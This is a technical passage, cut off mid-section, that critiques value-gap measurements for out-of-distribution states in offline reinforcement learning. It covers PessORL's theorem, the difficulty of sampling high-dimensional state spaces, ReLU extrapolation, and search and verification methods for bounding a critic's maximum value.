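The usual measure of separation is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the share of random pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar state in which the familiar state has the higher value, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means that every familiar state ranks above every unfamiliar one, and 0.5 is chance level.

Suppose the dataset contains five states with values of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, with a mean of 30. The state space also contains a thousand OOD states, and a researcher computes the sampled gap from a sample of only the OOD states. The table gives the results for four patterns of values. In the flat pattern, the five dataset states also each have a value of 30.

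| Values at OOD states | Sampled gap | True gap | Off-data excess | Data spread | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 29 | −1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.6 |
| All at 5 | −25 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1.0 |
| All at 30, data included | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All at 0, except one unsampled peak at 500 | −30 | 470 | 450 | 20 | 0.999 |

When every unfamiliar state has a value of 29, the sampled gap is negative, as Li and colleagues hoped. But 29 is higher than two of the five recorded values, so a random familiar state outranks a random unfamiliar one only three times in five. The true gap is 20, all of it due to spread.

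Lowering the OOD states' values to 5 makes the separation perfect, but the true gap is still 20. The highest value in the state space is the recorded 50 in both cases, and the true gap does not depend on anything below it. The gap computed over a sample of OOD states falls from −1 to −25. The sampled gap can therefore reflect improvements that leave the true gap unchanged, which is an advantage.

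The flat pattern has the smallest possible true gap and no separation. A freshly initialised network usually comes close to this pattern because it returns small, similar values for every state, so its gap may be close to zero before it has learned anything. A plot of the gap during training will therefore probably start near the supposedly ideal value.

In the pattern with the peak, almost every comparison between a familiar and an unfamiliar state is correct, and the sampled gap is the lowest in the table, but a single state raises the true gap to 470. A planner that compares the values of reachable states would go straight to that state if it came near. The peak barely changes AUROC, which is the proportion of correct comparisons, because it is only one state in a thousand. Random samples tend to miss such peaks because of the number of dimensions in the state space.

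The sampled gap ranks the value function with the hidden peak best and the flat one worst, and the true gap reverses that order. Calling both quantities "the value gap" and looking for a number near zero is therefore likely to cause confusion.

A tiny true gap can also occur when separation is worse than chance. Suppose every recorded state has a value of 30 and every OOD state has a value of 30.001. The true gap is 0.001 and AUROC is 0, because every OOD state has a higher value than every recorded one. This contradicts the claim that a gap close to zero indicates lower values at OOD states. The difference is tiny, but a policy that always picks the highest value depends only on the order of the values.

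The sampled gap can also be negative when separation is poor, because the data mean may be far above most of the data. If the recorded values are 10, 10, 10, 10 and 110, their mean is again 30. If every OOD state has a value of 20, the sampled gap is −10, but AUROC is only 0.2. Comparing the sampled maximum with the data median would avoid this problem, because if the maximum is below the median, at least half of the recorded states have higher values than every sampled state.

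### What a small gap does guarantee

The true gap still supports one useful statement. If it is at most η, then for every state in the state space

$$V(s)\le \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\mathcal{D}}[V(s')]+\eta.$$

No state, familiar or not, has a predicted value more than η above the data mean. This rules out the peak at 500, and ruling out peaks matters a lot for an agent that seeks out high values. But the bound doesn't establish separation, because it limits how high OOD values can go but doesn't place them below the familiar ones.

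The bound is also relative to the predicted mean, which may itself be wrong. Adding the same constant to V everywhere leaves the gap unchanged. Suppose the network overrates A, B and C by 30 each, giving them values of 38.1, 39 and 40, while X keeps its false value of 40. The gap is 0.97, the same as when all the values in the room were sensible. When X was 40 and the other squares were correct, the gap was 30.97. The value function has become worse, but the gap has shrunk because the recorded states are now overrated too. Backups can spread errors in this way, so a gap that falls during training may mean either that high values off the data are disappearing or that values on the data have risen to match them. Telling these apart requires looking at the mean as well as the gap.

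A sampled gap of zero or less does not provide even this limited guarantee. The maximum over some of the states cannot exceed the maximum over all of them, so the sampled gap is a lower bound on the true gap, apart from any error in the mean. If a sample contains a state with a value of 500, the true gap is at least 470, and more sampling cannot lower that bound. The researcher can also examine the state, and may find that it is physically impossible, such as a robot with its leg inside its torso. If the sample contains no such state, the value function may have no peaks, or the sample may have missed them.

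Two simple changes make the sampled measurement less misleading. Including the recorded states in the maximum keeps the gap from going negative and raises the lower bound. When all the OOD states are at 29, the reading becomes 20, the true gap, instead of −1. Reporting the highest sampled OOD value minus the highest recorded value then separates the spread among recorded values from any excess above them. This difference is −21 when the OOD states are at 29, and it is positive only when the sample contains a state rated above every recorded one. Neither change detects the peak at 500 if the sample misses it. The first reading is then 20 and the second is −50, while the true gap is 470.

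### The number depends on the scale of the rewards

A gap has the same units as the rewards. If the reward at the dock were 1,000 instead of 10, all the correct values would be a hundred times larger, and the gap would rise from 0.97 to 97. The best actions, the ranking of the squares and the AUROC would not change.

Whether a gap counts as "close to zero" also depends on the task's discount factor. If the reward is at most 1 per step, the largest possible value is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. A gap of 5 is half of that maximum in the first case and a twentieth of it in the second.

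One remedy is to divide the gap by the standard deviation of V on the data. In the five-state example the standard deviation is about 14.1, so a true gap of 20 is about 1.4 standard deviations and one of 470 is about 33. Dividing makes gaps comparable when only the scale of the rewards changes, but the result still depends on the data spread. It is also undefined for a flat value function, because the gap and the standard deviation are both zero.

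### What the theorem behind PessORL proves

Li and colleagues cite Theorem 4.2 in support of their non-positive gap. The theorem compares the average value over the data with the average value under a chosen distribution meant to favour OOD states. The second average is lower if the multiplier ε on the state penalty is large enough.

The theorem's conclusion doesn't bound the maximum OOD value. If the chosen distribution gives equal weight to the thousand OOD states with the hidden peak, their average value is 0.5, far below the data mean of 30, so the conclusion holds even though the true gap is 470. The conclusion doesn't imply good separation either. The dataset with values of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 110 has a higher mean than OOD states at 20, but four of its five values are lower than 20. No choice of ε could make the true gap negative, so a non-positive reading can't be a consequence of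 the theorem.

The proof itself has a further limit, which shows up in the update for a single round. Li and colleagues work with a table of values. Let d(s) be the probability of state s in the data and p(s) its probability under the chosen distribution. If the policy acts exactly as the recorded behaviour did, CQL's action penalty drops out and the update is

$$\hat V^{k+1}(s)=\mathcal{B}\hat V^{k}(s)-\varepsilon\,\frac{p(s)-d(s)}{d(s)},$$

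where 𝓑V̂ᵏ is the ordinary target. Suppose that the robot did visit X in one record out of a hundred and that A, B and C share the rest equally. The chosen distribution puts 0.97 on X and 0.01 on each of the others. The update lowers V(X) by 96ε and raises the other three values by about 0.97ε each. The data average stays where the ordinary target put it, while the average under the chosen distribution falls by about 93ε. In general, the difference between the averages moves by

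$$\varepsilon\sum_s\frac{\big(p(s)-d(s)\big)^2}{d(s)},$$

which is positive whenever the two distributions differ. A large enough ε therefore outweighs any difference in the opposite direction that the targets bring with them. The full proof lets the policy depart from the recorded behaviour, which adds a factor for each state and a term from CQL's penalty, but the argument is the same. The threshold for ε contains the values from the previous round, which the penalty has already altered, so the proof supplies a threshold for each round and not one number that is sure to work throughout training.

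Dividing by d(s) causes a problem at states with little or no data. If the robot visited X once in ten thousand records, the update would lower V(X) by about 9,700ε. If it never visited X, the formula would divide by zero. At a state with no data, the Bellman error and CQL's penalty both disappear from the training objective, leaving only the new penalty, which always decreases as V(X) decreases. If V is stored as a table and the penalty distribution is fixed, the objective therefore has no minimum, and training pushes V(X) toward minus infinity.

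So the theorem applies to rare states but not absent ones, even though Li and colleagues define unseen states as those missing from the training data. We could also read d(s) as the probability that the data-collecting policy visits a state, whether or not that state appears in the data. The theorem would then cover states that the policy could have reached but by chance didn't. It still wouldn't cover a square that the policy never enters.

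Li and colleagues also prove, in Theorem 4.1, that the learned values never exceed the true ones if the rewards and transitions are known exactly. Once they allow for errors from limited data, they can prove this only for recorded states and actions, and they say no bound is possible elsewhere. The two theorems favour opposite choices of ε. A large ε lowers OOD values relative to the data, but it also raises the values of familiar states, which can push them above the true values. Li and colleagues argue that both theorems can hold if CQL's action penalty is weighted suitably. In the room example, no weight achieves this, because the policy matches the recorded behaviour, so the action penalty is zero and any positive ε lifts A, B and C above their correct values.

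The program that produced the gap curves differs from the one in the theorem. Its log-sum-exp penalty pushes a state's value down less as that value falls, so V(X) doesn't fall without limit. And because ε drops to zero within the budget, it may not be as large as the theorem requires. On Hopper, where the budget is 0, meeting the budget puts the uncertainty-weighted average of the sampled values at or below the data mean, because the log-sum-exp is never less than that average. On Walker2d, where the budget is 10, the weighted average can exceed the data mean by up to 10 even when the budget is met.

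### A critic that gave unfamiliar traffic familiar values

The flat pattern has a counterpart in a simulated driving experiment. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* studies an agent that drives a car through a roundabout with up to four other vehicles. The other vehicles were either all cars or all bicycles during training, with equal probability, and a mix of the two during testing. There are 16 ways to make each of four vehicles a car or a bicycle, and training covered two of them.

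This separates familiar from unfamiliar states unusually clearly, since a combination of vehicles either occurs in training or does not. The difference also matters for driving, because an agent in mixed traffic has to deal with fast and slow vehicles at once. In the simulator's units, cars were 5 long and travelled at 23 to 25, while bicycles were 2 long and travelled at 4. For expert data, the researchers trained one policy on car traffic and another on bicycle traffic, and collected 320,000 successful runs of 12 steps each.

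They then plotted the predictions of a CQL-trained Q-function in mixed traffic beside the rewards the agent went on to collect. The plot separates failed and successful runs and marks the Q-function's average prediction for familiar traffic with a dashed line. The predictions for mixed traffic were similar to those for familiar traffic, which the researchers describe as a sign of memorising. The actual returns differed between failed and successful runs.

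Crashes occurred in mixed traffic, so the similar values were not simply correct. In the paper's table of test results, behaviour cloning averaged 37.7 crashes and PPO, a standard online algorithm, averaged 36.0. The proposed diffusion model, which generates a short plan of future states and actions, averaged 20.0. Average rewards were 7.50, 8.19 and 8.81, respectively. CQL's crashes and rewards appear only in a bar chart, and its Q-values only in the plot, so the paper gives no figure for how similar the Q-values were.

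The researchers did not compute a value gap or an AUROC, and neither can be determined by comparing average predictions. A single mixed-traffic state could have a very high value without changing the average much. But if the values really were similar throughout, a gap measured on this Q-function would reflect little besides the ordinary spread in the data, and it would look normal. The agent could not tell from the values that it was in unfamiliar traffic, or which situations were about to end in a crash.

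A likely explanation is that CQL penalises Q-values only at recorded states. None of these states contain mixed traffic, so the penalty never pushes down the values of states that do. *COMBO* (2021) presents an offline method that instead penalises Q-values at states generated by a learned model of the environment. It also tests a hybrid that trains on model-generated states too but keeps CQL's penalty at recorded ones. Over six random seeds, the hybrid did considerably worse than COMBO on tasks that required generalisation. This result concerns returns on other tasks, not the values in the roundabout, but it suggests that the choice of states to penalise matters in practice.

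## Why is the maximum hard to estimate when states have many dimensions?

The sampled gap is a lower bound on the true gap, and how far below it falls depends largely on the number of coordinates in a state. On a floor of 200 squares, a thousand random draws would include about 99% of them. A simulated robot's state is a list of 11 to 111 numbers, and a thousand draws cover almost none of the possible combinations.

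### Where random states fall

In the version that Li and colleagues used, Hopper's state has 11 coordinates: the robot's height, its tilt, three joint angles and six velocities. Walker2d and HalfCheetah have 17 coordinates each, and Ant has 111.

Suppose a researcher measures the gap on states drawn uniformly from PessORL's sampling box. In each coordinate, the box extends ten standard deviations either side of the mean, so the range within three standard deviations of the mean covers 30% of the box's width. That range contains at least eight-ninths of the coordinate's recorded values, whatever their distribution, and about 99.7% if they are normally distributed.

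A random draw has to land in this stretch in all d coordinates to resemble the data even roughly. The chance of that is 0.3 to the power d, which is about 1.8 in a million for Hopper, 1.3 in a billion for Walker2d and 9 × 10⁻⁵⁹ for Ant. A typical Hopper draw has seven or eight of its 11 coordinates more than three standard deviations from their means, and is about 5.8 times as far from the centre of the data as a typical recorded state.

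These figures overstate how much of the box the data occupy, because they ignore correlations between coordinates. Suppose the hip angle determines the knee angle to within half a standard deviation in every recording. Then, for any given hip angle, the familiar knee angles cover one-twentieth of the box's width instead of three-tenths. A walking robot's joints move together, so correlations like this probably restrict many of its coordinates.

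This affects PessORL's training as well as the measurement. If the program drew 256 states at each of a million training steps, about 450 of those 256 million states would lie within three standard deviations in every coordinate on Hopper. On Walker2d the expected number is 0.33, so the program would probably never draw one. A robot might well reach an unfamiliar state by leaning slightly further than in any recording, but samples from this box would hardly ever include such a state.

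The calculation also casts doubt on Li and colleagues' view that PessORL-uniform earned poor returns because it treats familiar and unfamiliar states alike. If every sampled state comes from the box, almost all of them are unfamiliar, so there are almost no familiar states to treat the same way. PessORL's weights could still matter by ranking distant states against one another.

### How many draws a peak requires

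Suppose V is very high in a region that fills a fraction p of the box. Each draw misses the region with probability 1 − p, so the number of draws n needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit satisfies

$$1-(1-p)^n \ge 0.95, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

A researcher needs about 3,000 draws to find a single peak among a thousand equally likely states. In a box with many dimensions, even a region that sounds large can have a tiny volume. A region that covers half the box's width in each of d dimensions fills only 1/2ᵈ of the box.

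| Robot | Coordinates | Draws to hit a region half the box's width | Draws to hit a region a tenth of the box's width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 6,100 | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah | 17 | 390,000 | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Ant | 111 | 8 × 10³³ | 3 × 10¹¹¹ |

A region one tenth as wide as the box is still two standard deviations wide in every coordinate. A computer evaluating ten million states a second would need about eight hours to find such a region on Hopper and about 950 years on Walker2d.

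The figures for Ant may overstate the difficulty. Of its 111 coordinates, 84 are contact forces, and users have reported that some versions of the simulator always return zero for them. A coordinate that never varies has a standard deviation of zero, so the box has no width in that direction. Reaching the half-width region in the remaining 27 coordinates would take about 400 million draws.

Random sampling is a reasonable test for errors that depend on one or two coordinates, even when states have many dimensions. For example, if V is too high whenever the robot's forward speed is more than five standard deviations above its mean, whatever the other coordinates are, the affected region fills a quarter of the box. About a dozen random draws would find it, on Hopper or on Ant. Random sampling is a poor test, however, for errors that need a particular combination of many coordinates.

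### The reading depends on the sample size

Adding draws to a sample can raise its maximum but never lower it. Suppose the values at random states are normally distributed, with a mean 60 below the data mean and a standard deviation of 20. With 100 draws, the highest value is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean of the random states, so the sampled gap averages −10. With 1,000 draws it averages about 5, with 10,000 about 17, and with a million about 37. Increasing the number of draws therefore changes the sampled gap from reassuring to worrying, even though the value function stays the same.

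Gaps from different papers can therefore be compared only if the papers used the same number of draws. A plot of the sampled gap against the number of draws would be more informative than a single gap, because it would show whether the maximum was still rising when sampling stopped.

A researcher could try to extend such a plot to an infinite sample using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in samples. They would take all the sampled values above a high threshold, fit a curve to how quickly these become rarer as they increase, and estimate the maximum as the point where the curve ends.

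This could work if V has one broad, smooth hill and some draws land near its top. The states whose values are within a small ε of the maximum then form roughly an ellipsoid with a radius proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε to the power d/2, where d is the number of coordinates. The maximum therefore exceeds the threshold by d/2 + 1 times the average amount by which the sampled values above the threshold exceed it. This multiple is 2 with two coordinates, 9.5 with 17, and 56.5 with 111.

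In practice, the researcher doesn't know that V has this shape and has to estimate the multiple from the sample. Even with 1,000 values above the threshold, a 95% interval for the multiple on Walker2d would run from about 7 to 17. On Ant, the interval would include curves that never end, so the method would give no upper limit.

Extrapolation can't account for an isolated peak that the sample misses. If the peak is a tenth of the box's width in each of Hopper's coordinates, a million random draws will miss it with a probability of about 99.999%. The sample, and any estimate extrapolated from it, will then be the same as if the peak did not exist.

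### Values that rise without limit

The choice of box is arbitrary because these robots' state spaces have no bounds. The choice matters when V keeps changing away from the data, as many neural networks do. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes ReLU units as common in deep reinforcement learning. A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise.

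Each unit is either on or off at a given state, and the pattern of on and off units divides the state space into regions. Within a region the network's output is linear, meaning that it changes at a constant rate in any fixed direction. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that every straight line outward from the origin eventually enters one region and stays there. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, so a line that leaves a region cannot return to it and must at some point run out of new ones. Far enough out along a direction v, therefore,

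$$V(t\mathbf{v}) = a_{\mathbf{v}} + b_{\mathbf{v}}\,t,$$

where t is the distance and a and b depend only on the direction. If b is positive in even one direction, V has no maximum and the true gap is infinite. Averaging Q over the policy's actions, as PessORL does to obtain V, does not prevent this. The actions lie between −1 and 1, so they can change Q only by a limited amount, while the distance t has no limit.

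The proof doesn't establish how far out the straight stretch begins. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that it begins almost immediately outside the training data. They trained ReLU networks on various curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions beyond the training range. The lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The researchers also proved that the slope settles at a rate proportional to 1/t, but this proof covers only infinitely wide two-layer networks under idealised training. In their experiments, the pattern held for networks of different depths and widths.

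Suppose, for example, that on Walker2d, V rises by 0.5 for each standard deviation in each of the 17 coordinates. If the coordinates are independent, V has a standard deviation of about 2 on the data. At the best corner of the box, which is 10 standard deviations from the mean in every coordinate, V is 0.5 × 10 × 17 = 85 above its data mean. The highest V among 1,000 random draws from the box is about 38 above that mean, less than half as much. Doubling the width of the box doubles both numbers, to 170 and about 76, even though the value function is unchanged.

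A wide box can also make a value function look better than it is. If V falls steadily in every direction away from the data, draws from a wider box have lower values, and the sampled gap becomes more negative. A researcher who wanted a negative gap could get one by widening the box. Measuring the gap at several widths, such as 2, 5, 10 and 20 standard deviations, would reveal this.

Training that lowers a network's output inside a box does not guarantee a low output outside it. Hein and colleagues tested image classifiers, whose confidence is the probability they give to their top answer. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the confidence reached 99.9%. For ordinary networks trained on four datasets, the median factor was between 1.5 and 28.1. They then trained networks to have low confidence on noise within the valid range of pixel values. The median factor rose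 from 8.1 to 45.3 on one dataset and stayed at 9.9 on another, but scaling the noise far enough always produced high confidence. Although a classifier's confidence is not a value function, it grows because of the same linear stretches.

These results may not extend to other kinds of unit. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, examined GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Their trained network diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit rises in a straight line on one side and flattens to zero on the other. A likely reason is that a network contains units facing in both directions. If the last hidden layer is made of units with a bounded output, such as tanh, the network's output stays bounded too, but Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated well only when the target resembled tanh.

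### What layer normalisation changes

Layer normalisation is a common way to stop values from growing without limit. At each hidden layer, it subtracts the average of the units' outputs and divides by their standard deviation, so a state far from the data cannot produce ever-larger outputs there. Ball and colleagues show that this limits the Q-function. If w is the vector of weights in the last layer, they derive

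$$|Q(s,a)| \le \lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert$$

for every state and action, in the data or not. The printed bound is too tight for the usual form of layer normalisation, which gives the vector of n hidden units a length of √n and not 1. With 256 units the bound should be 16 times larger, and any learned scaling or constant term would change it further. It is finite in either case, so the true gap is finite too, and beyond some width a larger box should make little difference.

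A finite limit can still be much higher than the values on the data. Ball and colleagues argue that values at unfamiliar actions are unlikely to be much greater than those already in the data. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) disputes this with a small test adapted from one of theirs. The training points lie in a circle, and the target is each point's distance from the centre, multiplied by a reward scale. The network's predictions outside the circle grew very large without layer normalisation. Adding it made them smaller, but they were still higher than those inside.

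The target function also keeps rising outside the circle, so high predictions there are not errors in themselves, and the test is less damning than it sounds. It does show that the shape of the learned function beyond the data depends on the network and the scale of the rewards. With layer normalisation in place, raising the reward scale from 1 to 100 lowered predictions outside the circle relative to those inside, and the difference was clearer in a plot covering a range five times as wide. Multiplying the rewards by a constant can evidently change the ranking of states that a network learns, even though it leaves the correct ranking unchanged.

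Linear growth also affects how the gap changes during training. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) measures how strongly a training step at one input changes a network's output at others. In an ordinary two-layer ReLU network, the change was larger at distant inputs than at near ones. Raising the value of a recorded state can therefore raise values at the edge of the sampling box by even more. With layer normalisation, the change stayed close to the trained input.

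*WOMBET* (2026), a method for transferring a robot's experience from one task to another, still uses layer normalisation to keep Q-values bounded when the policy encounters states and actions outside its offline data. It also trains several Q-functions and uses the lowest prediction, which gives some protection where they disagree. Two value functions trained on the same data can have very different gaps just because only one of them uses layer normalisation.

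### Random inputs and worst-case inputs

In the Walker2d example, the best corner was 85 above the data mean, while the best of 1,000 random draws was only 38 above it. The difference grows with dimension. On Ant, with the same slope in each of the 111 coordinates, the best corner would be 555 above the mean and the best random draw about 98.

The maximum is hard to estimate when states have many dimensions because a random change to a state is mostly in directions that have little effect on V. Suppose V is linear near a state, with a slope vector **w**. A step of length r in the direction of **w** raises V by r‖**w**‖. A step of the same length in a random direction typically changes V by only about r‖**w**‖/√d, because its length is spread over the d dimensions of the state. The random step has to be about √d times longer to change V by the same amount, which is 3.3 times longer for Hopper,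 4.1 for Walker2d and 10.5 for Ant.

The same factor appears in research on image classifiers. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that a linear classifier tolerates random noise about √d times larger than the smallest change that would flip its decision. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which consists of 3,072 numbers, the factor is about 55. Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derives bounds for nonlinear classifiers, which depend on how sharply the boundary between two decisions curves. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extends the analysis to other kinds of random noise.

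Hein and colleagues measured how misleading random inputs can be to classifiers trained in three ways on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories. The first was ordinary training. The second also trained the network to have low confidence on random noise images. The third did the same on noise images that a search had altered to raise the network's confidence. For the test on searched noise, they let the search change each pixel of a random noise image by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average confidence, which cannot be below 0.1 with ten categories.

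| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on random noise | Trained on searched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Searched noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |

After training on random noise, the network could use its confidence to separate familiar photographs from noise perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. But the search found nearby images on which its confidence averaged 0.985. The AUROC fell to 0.032 because the network was more confident about these images than about real photographs.

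A gap measured on random states after PessORL's training has a similar weakness, since the penalty also uses random states. PessORL's penalty concentrates on the highest values in each sample, which is harsher than treating all noise images alike, but it can only lower values that appear in a sample. Gradient ascent on V would be a more demanding test, although it may end at a state that the robot could never reach.

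Whether random states or states found by search matter more depends on how the agent uses its predictions. When a random push knocks a robot off its path, the robot ends up in a state like those in the random test. A planner that compares thousands of possible next states and picks the one with the highest value is much closer to a search, so it will find errors that random sampling misses.

### When the state is an image

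Many agents receive camera images instead of joint angles. Pixel values have limits, so the researcher doesn't have to choose the bounds, but networks can still give extreme outputs within those limits. When Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images and then clipped the pixels back into the valid range, ordinary classifiers had over 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images.

Uniform noise is also a narrow test. The average brightness of an image made of 3,072 independent random numbers between 0 and 1 is 0.5, with a standard deviation between images of only about 0.005, so nearly every draw looks like the same grey static. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, but two independent random pixels are within 0.1 of each other only 19% of the time. The chance that 100 separate pairs of neighbours would all be this close is about 10⁻⁷².

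For a robot with a camera, a plausible unfamiliar image might be the charging dock with the lights off, or a person standing in front of it. Random pixels will never produce either, so a low value on static doesn't show how the robot would rate a dark room. The lower rows of Hein and colleagues' table support this. Training on random noise reduced confidence on noise to its minimum, but left confidence almost unchanged on photographs of other objects and of classrooms. Confidence did fall sharply on house numbers, so training on noise can help with some real images, but the noise result can't be used to predict which ones.

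### Why actions are easier to sample

The action-value gap avoids several of these difficulties. These tasks define the box of possible actions, with each coordinate between −1 and 1. Actions also have fewer coordinates than states, because a robot has fewer motors than numbers describing its position and movement. Hopper has three action coordinates, Walker2d six and Ant eight. A 95% chance of hitting a region half as wide as the box in each coordinate requires about 24 random draws on Hopper, 190 on Walker2d and 770 on Ant.

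A learned Q-function tends to give its highest values to actions that random sampling rarely picks. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* reports a test in which a Q-function was trained only on recorded states and actions, and a policy was then trained to choose the actions with the highest Q. The researchers measured each action's length as a fraction of the maximum, which only the corners of the box of allowed actions reach. On hopper-medium, recorded actions averaged 0.62 and the policy's actions averaged 0.95. Layer normalisation lowered the policy's average only to 0.94.

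A uniformly random action on Hopper has a length of 0.95 or more about once in 1,700 draws, so a few thousand draws are enough to reach the corners of the action box. A computer can evaluate that many at each recorded state. The simulated robotic hand has 24 action coordinates in the pen-twirling task, and the policy's actions there had an average length of 0.99. Hitting even a region half as wide as the box in each coordinate would take about 50 million draws per state.

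## Can the maximum be searched for or bounded more reliably?

Random draws are a poor way to find the highest value in a box with many dimensions. A program can do better by moving each draw towards higher values, which usually gives a stronger lower limit on the maximum. It can also analyse the network's weights and calculate an upper limit that no state in the box exceeds. If L is the highest value found, U the calculated upper limit and m the mean of V on the data, then

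$$L-m\;\le\;\Delta\;\le\;U-m.$$

Δ is the true gap over the box. Over an unbounded state space, a ReLU network's values may increase without limit. If L and U are close together, a researcher knows the gap almost exactly.

### Climbing towards high values

Gradient ascent keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the state. At each step the program calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which V changes with each coordinate, and moves the state a little in that direction. If a coordinate leaves the box, the program puts it back on the edge:

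$$s_{t+1}=\Pi_{\text{box}}\big(s_t+\eta\,\nabla_s V(s_t)\big).$$

Here η is the step size and Π is the correction that returns the state to the box. Measuring every coordinate in standard deviations first helps, because a step of 0.1 means something different for an angle than for a velocity.

In the earlier Walker2d example, a climb from any starting state reaches the best corner, 85 above the data mean, while 1,000 random draws got less than half that far above the mean. *Hill Climbing on Value Estimates for Search-control in Dyna* (2019) uses a noisy version of this climb to choose states for an agent to practise on. The agent learned from fewer samples in several tasks, so climbing V over states is practical. The paper used the climb for training, though, not to find errors in V.

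A climb can fail even on a tiny network. Suppose V depends only on a robot's lean, x, through two ReLU units:

$$V(x)=10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-20\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

V is 10 when the robot is upright (x = 0) and falls to 0 at x = −1 and x = 1. If gradient ascent starts at x = −0.8, the slope is 10 and the state soon reaches the peak. If it starts at x = −3, both units are off, so the slope is zero and the state never moves. In a larger network, gradient ascent can also stop at a local maximum that is lower than the highest one.

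The usual remedy is to restart the search from many different states. The number of restarts needed depends on how much of the box slopes up to the highest peak, which may be far more than the peak covers. If the peak spans a tenth of the box's width in each of Hopper's 11 coordinates, a 95% chance of hitting it takes about 3 × 10¹¹ random draws. If the slope leading to it spans half the box's width in each coordinate, the same chance takes about 6,100 restarts, or 1.2 million gradient steps at 200 steps each. Restarts find a spike on flat ground no faster than random draws do, because no slope leads to it.

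The cross-entropy method searches without a gradient. It samples a batch of states from a normal distribution, keeps the highest-valued ones, fits a new normal distribution to them and repeats. It can cross small flat patches and dips, but the distribution has a single centre and tends to settle on one peak, so it needs restarts too. It also needs large batches. On Ant, where states have 111 dimensions, 100 kept states per round are too few to fit a full normal distribution because they span at most 99 dimensions.

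*CAQL* (Ryu, Chow and colleagues, 2019) compared gradient ascent and the cross-entropy method with an exact solver, though the search was for the best action at a given state. Each method was used to compute the maximum in the Q-learning target. On Hopper, averaged over 320 combinations of settings and random seeds, the agent's return was 352 with the exact solver, 252 with gradient ascent and 242 with the cross-entropy method. On a simulated humanoid with a restricted range of actions, the exact solver did worst even with each method's best settings, with a return of 460 against 623 for gradient ascent and 530 for the cross-entropy method. Ryu and colleagues suspect that their small network modelled the harder task badly, so that finding its true maximum meant finding its errors. A test for inflated values should find such errors, even though finding them during training hurts the agent.

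### Reporting a search, and what a failed one means

A search result is hard to interpret without the search budget, so a report should give the region, the starting states, the number of restarts, the steps per restart and the step size. It should also show how the best value rose as restarts accumulated. The starting states should include the recorded states so that the reading can't be negative.

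Counting how often different restarts reached the same peak also helps estimate the chance that the next restart will find a new one. By a method that goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, that chance is roughly the share of restarts whose peak no other restart reached. If 40 of 1,000 restarts ended at such peaks, the chance is about 4%. The method does not estimate how high the new peak would be.

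Failing to find a higher value does not prove that none exists, however much compute the search uses. *SoundnessBench* (2024) contains networks with 206 planted inputs at which a stated property is false. The networks were trained to satisfy the property almost everywhere else, so that gradient searches would miss these inputs. Critics (networks that learn V or Q) rarely have deliberately hidden peaks, but repeatedly finding high values by gradient ascent and training them away could leave mainly the peaks that gradient ascent misses.

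An annual competition for neural-network verifiers, programs that try to prove such properties, gives some idea of how often search alone misleads. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an entrant, SobolBox, that sampled inputs, improved the most extreme ones and sometimes declared a property true because it had found no violation. The organisers marked 55 of its 1,494 answers as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The count rose to 437 when they also accepted counterexamples that fell short by up to a millionth, but a difference that small wouldn't matter for a value gap.

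### Calculating an upper limit

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to obtain U. The program starts with the range of each coordinate and works out the range of each unit, layer by layer. In the two-unit example, if x ranges from −1 to 1, the first unit ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1. Since the second unit lowers V, the highest combination is 10 × 2 − 20 × 0 = 20, twice the true maximum of 10. The bound is too high because it combines the first unit's output at x = 1 with the second unit's output at x = 0 or below, and the robot cannot have both leans at once.

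This looseness builds up with depth. If a layer has 256 inputs, weights of 1/16 or −1/16, and inputs that each range r either side of their centre, the calculated range of each unit before its ReLU is 16r either side. But if the signs of the weights are random, such a layer at most roughly doubles the distance between two inputs. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, accept that the bound "can be quite weak for general networks", and train their networks to make it tight. Ordinary critics aren't trained this way. A box 20 standard deviations wide is also a large domain, and *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that interval methods often give useless bounds on large domains.

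Linear relaxation is tighter because it keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. The program encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and combines the lines through the network. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the lines for a ReLU whose input z ranges from a negative number ℓ to a positive number u:

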